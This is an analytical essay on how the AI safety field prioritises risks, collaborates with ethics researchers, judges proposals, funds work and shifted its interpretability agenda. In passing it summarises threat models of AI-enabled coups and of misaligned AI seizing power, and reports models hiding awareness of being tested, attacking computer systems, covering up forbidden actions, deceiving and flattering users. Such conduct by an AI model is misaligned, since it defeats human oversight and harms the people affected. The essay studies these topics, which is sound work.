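The panel took misalignment, the AI safety community's traditional worry, seriously, but gave it about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as power centralisation or an AI race. The panel also put the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm and from inequality above 10% even with safeguards, though neither features much in discussions of p(doom).

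In a separate question, respondents could pick up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns, and no single risk dominated. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

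The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the organisers showed participants charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons people had given. The main results don't separate the rounds, so they don't show whether the experts persuaded one another. The survey form also filled in people's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

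Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists may be most worried about their own subject. If specialists exaggerated, the probabilities would be too high, but the ranking of risks would be distorted only if some exaggerated more than others, for example if weapons experts exaggerated more than privacy experts. The panel was also 79% European or North American, and its members had no record of accurate forecasting.

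The definition of catastrophe is probably a bigger problem. It covers both a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, though the loss is far less extreme, and cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year. An expert thinking of money could give cyberattacks a high probability while expecting few people to die. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the categories overlap, so the 24 probabilities should not be combined. None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk.

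Other AI researchers rank their worries differently. Karanam, who read thousands of survey responses from AI researchers for a project at University College London, reports that only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and that it was not among the top ten concerns. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can believe this and still worry most about something they consider certain.

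### What counts as safety research

The published literature on AI safety hardly mentions extinction, which challenges critics who say the field studies nothing else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic work on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight types of risk.

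The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training data has the wrong labels. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions, and the third with badly specified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

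This shows that much research on making AI safe has nothing to do with extinction, but it is weak evidence about the AI safety community. The word "robust" brought in many ordinary machine learning papers by people who may have no ties to that community. The review also left out LessWrong and most unpublished papers, where the community does much of its work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. Critics of a close-knit community and defenders who cite these 383 papers are therefore talking about different groups of people.

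In *From doomsday to due diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh argues that equating safety with preventing extinction sidelines engineers who are fixing today's systems, and may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme cases. She still wants unlikely catastrophes to stay on the agenda.

In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sampled the AI safety community more directly. They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and other social effects of AI. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to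 three labels.

Only safety papers dealt much with AI that improves itself, systems that collude, or models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer, while software that manages workers, the unequal effects of AI's environmental costs, and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions got much attention only in ethics papers. Both fields studied opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Safety papers also gave considerable attention to risks that build up across society, so their coverage wasn't limited to sudden takeover.

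The wording of the safety and ethics papers has grown more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Safety researchers may have broadened their interests. It might also be that everyone now studies language models or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, that people increasingly write their papers with AI and end up with the same style.

Safety papers focus more than the Delphi panel did on faults inside a system, such as a badly specified goal or a misleading test. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation are harder to study as faults of this kind. Saeri and colleagues argue that such dangers need competition policy and labour protections more than work by developers' safety teams. Counting papers will therefore understate how much the community cares about these dangers. For instance, when asked where to invest more, the leaders at the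 February 2026 Summit favoured policy and advocacy over technical research.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

People in two fields can study different dangers and still learn from each other if they work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested whether AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

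The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety specialists and 68.2% for ethics specialists. The overall figure is higher than both because each collaboration between the two fields counts in both fields' percentages but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within a field.

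This arithmetic works only if the total excludes everyone whose papers used keywords from both lists, and they were 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. So the 83.1% describes how specialists collaborate with other specialists. It is still well above the roughly 50% that would result if they chose collaborators without regard to field. But the network also has a large mixed group between the two communities, though this group may connect them less than its size suggests, since an author needed only one keyword from the other list to be counted in it.

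Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics specialists. When they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between the fields.

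The distances between authors are also less dramatic than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Counting each shared paper as one step, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety specialist and an ethics specialist were connected within five steps. Random labels would have given 21.5%, so the fields are further apart than chance would produce. But pairs of ethics specialists were connected even less often, at 15.0%.

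Separation has drawbacks even if each field studies worthwhile problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields merely coexist, each can reinvent the other's ideas, and problems that fall between them may go unstudied. For example, a test for dangerous persuasion could miss that a model manipulates some groups much more easily than others. However, writing papers together is only one way for the fields to learn from each other, and these data don't measure how much they read each other's work.

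### How AI-enabled coups joined the list

The danger that people will use AI to seize power quickly gained a place among the threat models being studied, which would be surprising if a shared worldview closed people's minds to new dangers. The best-known statement of this danger is a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute. Davidson had previously worked on how fast AI might improve, and an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, introduces coups as his more recent subject. Hadshar had analysed the AI timelines from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

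Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* gives three reasons why advanced AI would make coups easier. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret, hard-to-detect loyalties. A few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as strategic planning or hacking. It lists heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and describes even established democracies as at risk.

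The careers organisation 80,000 Hours took up the idea almost at once. Its profile of the problem first appeared on 24 April 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It announced in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* that it had put AI-enabled power grabs near the top. By January 2026, when Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list, "extreme power concentration" ranked second, behind power-seeking AI and ahead of engineered pandemics. A month later, most of the Summit attendees who shared their answers wanted more work on it.

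A community that refused to look beyond rogue AI would be unlikely to have done this in under a year. But the speed also suggests that a few well-placed people can change what everyone else considers important. The danger reached second place on an influential list while the literature on it was still thin. *New 80k problem profile*, whose writer also wrote a longer version of the profile, called it "one of the only write-ups there is" on the overall risk. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours had tagged 14 items on its site with the topic, and 11 of them were podcasts.

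Some people may have changed their minds because they found the argument convincing, while others may have followed 80,000 Hours or the memos that circulated before the Summit. Nobody seems to have asked people for their views before and after they read the paper, so the dates don't show whether people were persuaded or deferred to others.

The Delphi panel offers some independent support for the result. Its members, most of whom have no obvious tie to Forethought or 80,000 Hours, ranked power centralisation in their top five for severity and second among their greatest concerns. Their category was broader and included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as outright seizures of power. Still, if a few central people led the change, they moved the community towards a danger that a wider group of experts also feared.

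People who already held the superintelligence worldview could also easily add coups to the dangers they studied. Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to take power. Someone who already expected such systems had to change only their idea of who would control them. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* connected coups to the older danger of AI takeover, arguing that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

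Researchers in AI ethics had been writing about unequal power for years, and Roytburg and Miller used terms such as "power asymmetry" and "digital colonialism" to identify AI ethics papers. These researchers were mostly concerned with existing companies and governments, so they were not making the same argument as AI safety researchers. Still, it is suggestive that the subject rose up the AI safety agenda after insiders restated it in terms of superhuman AI. A harder test of the community's openness would be a danger that an outsider identified and that doesn't require superhuman AI.

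### Priority or bias?

People can neglect a danger without misjudging how serious it is. Effective altruists usually compare problems by how much harm they could do, how few people work on them and how much an extra person could achieve. 80,000 Hours presents its list of problems as a best guess at which ones "most need more people working on them". On this defence, a researcher who works on misalignment and ignores biased hiring software is leaving that problem to other specialists.

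The defence explains some of the mismatch with the Delphi ranking. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, covered only five years, and set the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction this century could accept every number in the study and still spend no time on false information. Ranking a danger highly also doesn't always mean people should rush to work on it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* advises most people only to bear the risk in mind for now, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

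Critics reply that a focus on unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming today, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Some engineers object in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. These complaints are mostly about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous harm against a certain but smaller one, and about what kind of work is useful. Neither is evidence that the other side has its facts wrong.

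The priority defence can also count against crowding into the gravest danger. Suppose danger A is five times as large as danger B, 1,000 people work on A and 50 on B, and each doubling of the workforce on a danger removes a tenth of it. Adding 50 people to B would double its workforce and remove 10% of B. Adding them to A would increase its workforce by 5% and remove about 0.7% of A, which is equivalent to less than 4% of B, so they would do much more good working on B. Someone who is really setting priorities should therefore become less keen on a subject as others join it, unless the danger seems to have grown. The Summit attendees' wish for slightly less emphasis on misaligned takeover fits this pattern, though a change of fashion could also explain it.

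Better evidence would come from asking AI safety researchers to forecast the harms they set aside, such as how many people will lose money to AI-generated scams in the next year or two, or how often courts will find that an automated system discriminated. If they do about as well as ethics researchers and superforecasters, they probably understand these harms and have chosen to work on something else. If their forecasts are consistently too low, their worldview may be leading them to underestimate the problem. The same test would work on ethics researchers, with questions about what AI systems will soon be able to do.

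Researchers could also check their reasons. The team behind the Delphi study plans to compare the public documents of AI developers and other large companies with the experts' concerns. Someone could do the same for AI safety organisations and ask each one why it passes over the dangers it leaves out. If an organisation answers that other people are already working on a danger, anyone can check by counting those people, and the organisation ought to change course if there are none.

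## Do AI safety researchers share a taste, and does it steer money and careers?

Researchers who agree about which dangers matter most still have to choose projects. If they also share a research taste, the same kinds of proposal will keep winning grants and jobs, whoever reviews them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The study was designed to test whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals, which required first measuring how often experienced researchers agree with one another.

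### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship that Anthropic runs. They had Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, infer questions that might have prompted these proposals. They added some questions of their own, and the model wrote new proposals in response. After several rounds of filtering, they had 45 questions with three proposals each.

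Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. They came from MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and Constellation, a research centre. Four researchers independently read each set of three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person could revise their scores.

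To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. With 370 comparisons, the 53% agreement rate is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

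We can translate this into a correlation. Suppose that, for each researcher, the difference between two proposals' scores follows a bell curve, and that r is the correlation between two researchers' differences. The chance that they prefer the same proposal is then

½ + arcsin(r)/π

An agreement rate of 53% implies an r of about 0.09. If the researchers had nearly the same taste, with r at 0.9, they would agree 86% of the time. With r at 0.09, even two separate panels of ten, each averaging its members' ratings, would prefer the same proposal only about 67% of the time.

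Low agreement could mean that people's judgments are noisy, or that each person has a steady but different taste. The recorded discussions suggest some of both. In 32% of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 44%, the two people expected a technique or a future AI system to behave differently, or gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Asking people to rate the same proposals again a month later would better separate noise from taste.

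Either way, these ten people did not have a uniform taste in the proposals they read. But those proposals were rather alike, because one model had written them all and the filtering had removed the weakest. The human proposals behind them also came from just three areas: AI control (preventing harm from systems that may be misaligned), "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make faulty to study the fault) and scalable oversight. People who favour the same research directions can still disagree about which of several similar proposals is best, so a shared taste could operate at the level of whole directions. AE Studio's survey found that alignment researchers could predict their colleagues' favourites at that level quite well.

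### How 53% became 77%

Baig and colleagues describe a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this combines two changes. Six of the 15 points come from counting only confident judgments, and the other nine came after discussion. That nine-point rise could easily be chance, because there were only 76 confident comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion.

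If the rise is real, discussion may have corrected mistakes. Correcting a misreading would make people agree more with pairs they hadn't spoken to, while simply giving in to a partner would give them no reason to. But discussion could also have led each pair back to arguments that everybody in the field already knows, which would bring separate pairs closer together without making either of them right. People may also have stopped calling a judgment "strong" once a partner had challenged it, leaving only the easier cases in that row of the table. The study can't settle this because it compared the proposals with opinions, not results.

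Baig and colleagues built their test for AI models using only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals, with estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals.

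The filters produce part of this agreement. Requiring a two-point gap on a five-point scale removes the close calls, where people are most likely to differ. Baig and colleagues also checked the filters on the same ratings, which may make 77% a little too high, though they think their method of estimating agreement lowers the figure slightly. The filtering makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but 53% is a better guess at how often two reviewers would agree about similar proposals in a grant round.

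The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. Baig and colleagues suggest using the test to check whether training improves a model's research judgment. If companies do that, the preferences of ten people from two institutions could influence what automated researchers choose to work on.

### Taste against results

Researchers could agree completely and still have poor taste. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another August 2026 study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is unusual in that it compares researchers' ideas with the results of trying them.

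Chen and colleagues set AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, ran each one for about half an hour on a single chip and built on one another's results. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score on several benchmarks, and they rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

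They also paid 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours proposing a method. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model.

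The agents, though, tried roughly 150 methods per failure, while the researchers had about four ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing a result. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best idea for a given failure would still come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that trying many methods works, but weak evidence that the researchers chose badly. Chen and colleagues also decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

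A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is harder to explain away. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, one per run, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. If the researchers had been good at spotting promising starting points, the first set should have done better, although the agents could drop a human idea after giving it a fair try.

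The human ideas were not especially original either. An AI judge scored their novelty at 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. The agents stuck closely to the dominant literature, and 98% of their sycophancy methods were of one type. When Chen and colleagues made some agents propose only novel methods, the benchmark scores were as good or better. In a broader test of behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

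All this evidence concerns failures that public benchmarks can measure. The comparison with people also used only models of two to seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Research taste probably matters most where there is no benchmark, such as when deciding whether a safety method would still work on a system more capable than its supervisors. Chen and colleagues also warn that the 28 researchers they studied may not represent the field's strongest.

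### Where the staff, papers and places go

A shared taste can steer careers only through the jobs and money that exist. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field based on about two hours' work per entry, estimates the share of staff on safety teams at five leading AI companies. The share is less than 5% at the company where it is highest and less than 1% where it is lowest.

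Even so, companies employ most of the people in the largest line of work listed in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, which is adjusting models' behaviour through training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do this work "in some sense", and most of the industry funds it. *Reverse engineering*, from the same review, estimates that 100 to 200 people work on taking models apart to see how they compute. Another 10 to 50 work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Their funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, British and Canadian government institutes, and companies.

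Arb Research's catalogue names funders but not amounts, so it can't show what share of the field each funder pays for. (Coefficient Giving also funded the catalogue.) But the staff estimates suggest that company managers, who have products to ship, control more technical safety jobs than philanthropists do.

Papers and blog posts are easier to count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists about 770 outputs under 74 research agendas, not counting its separate lists for each company. They fall into these broad areas:

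| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling models, mostly without looking inside them | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and attacks on current models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many agents, and whose values AI should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

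Three areas account for almost four fifths of the list, but no single agenda has more than 8% of it, which is some evidence that researchers don't all work on the same thing. Still, the number of agendas depends on how finely the reviewers divided them, and many would fail together if future AI worked very differently from today's language models. The reviewers also concede that they mostly found "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already be written up as a paper. The counts are also approximate, and AE Studio complained that its entry gave invented titles for three outputs and a made-up link to a critique.

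The catalogue also matches agendas to problems that are central to one traditional view of alignment. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help with the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. Some problems may get less work because they are less important or because nobody knows how to start. Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in December 2024 that the second reason applies across the field, which he said rewards people for choosing tractable problems over the ones that matter most.

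Fellowships influence which of these agendas will have staff in a few years. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only about 80. By dividing up those places, MATS decides how many newcomers each agenda gets. It consulted experts with a range of views on existential risk from AI and kept their names private so that they could be frank. That probably helps, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how varied the advisers are.

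MATS has also used this power to widen the field. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in AI governance.

Much less is public about how MATS chooses the fellows themselves. A web document from May 2026, *MATS fellow selection*, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. It names no author or publisher, so these figures need confirmation. A companion page, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, describes a score for how applicants ranked the risks from AI. If MATS used such a score to screen applicants, it selected partly for worldview.

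The same site has some evidence against a single shared taste among mentors. Interpretability mentors seem to value mathematics, while control mentors favour software engineering. MATS also gave some applicants a test of research taste. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an applicant ranked by at least one mentor's group outscored an unranked applicant only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

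### Interpretability changes course

Interpretability is a good test of whether a favoured agenda can lose its position. For years, the field's most ambitious goal was to explain everything inside a neural network. A popular method was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of simpler "features", each ideally standing for one concept. In the 2025 catalogue, the agenda built around this idea had 44 outputs and reverse engineering had 33. "Pragmatic interpretability", which applies simpler tools to immediate safety problems, had three.

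By then, opinion was already shifting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported poor results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and given them lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a new emphasis on tasks that show whether a method works on today's models.

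Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partial answers were needed more. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Anthropic also had to investigate actual misbehaviour, such as models attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

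One of these new tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model's internal activity represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

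These changes count against the idea that a shared taste locks the field into an agenda. Two of the best-known teams publicly gave up a goal that had defined their work, and DeepMind's team had published the negative results itself. But both teams moved towards work with quick, measurable benefits. They may have responded to the same evidence, or Anthropic's team may have found the change easier because DeepMind's had gone first. Someone who shares Wentworth's worry could see this as another retreat from a hard problem to an easier one.

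Researchers may also have given up on interpreting individual neurons too early. They turned to sparse autoencoders largely because of "superposition", the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that much of the field, himself included, had misread the main evidence for this theory. The best-known examples came from an old image model, and he attributes its hard-to-interpret neurons to design flaws and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

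Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, dozens of papers relied on a doubtful assumption drawn from the same few examples, which would be a clear case of correlated errors in research. In that case, the original goal may be more achievable than it seemed when the two teams turned away from it. His essay also shows that an insider who had once accepted the theory could publish a direct attack on it.

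### Can gatekeepers narrow a field whose judges disagree?

Even if two reviewers agree barely more often than chance, a shared taste could still keep unusual work out, depending on how reviewers' opinions turn into decisions. Suppose five people judge proposals independently, and each has a 60% chance of liking a conventional proposal and a 20% chance of liking an unusual one.

| How the five decide | Conventional proposal gets money | Unusual proposal gets money |
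|---|---|---|
| Each controls a separate fund, and one yes is enough | 99% | 67% |
| They form one committee and need a majority | 68% | 6% |
| Each controls a fund, but all copy the same adviser | 60% | 20% |

The same people with the same opinions are more than 11 times as likely to fund the unusual proposal when each controls a separate budget as when they vote together. Disagreement among judges therefore preserves variety only if each judge can fund proposals independently. A field funded by one large committee could look quite uniform even if its members argue about every application.

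Gatekeepers can also narrow a field before anyone reviews a proposal. The 93 proposals used in the TASTE study all came from three areas, so any proposal a fellow chose would be in one of them.

Li's results on grant reviewers are a reason to keep insiders as reviewers, but funders would probably protect variety better by giving several insiders with different agendas their own budgets than by putting them all on one panel. MATS already does something similar by letting mentors choose their own fellows, though it still decides centrally how many places each mentor gets.

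Nobody has shown how much AI safety's gatekeepers narrow the field. MATS could provide evidence by publishing how many places the mentors in each agenda asked for and how many they got. If success rates are similar across agendas, the shortage of work on some problems probably starts with who applies. If mentors in unpopular agendas are turned down much more often, outside experts could compare their rejected applications with successful ones, without knowing which were which, to judge whether the rejected ones were weaker.
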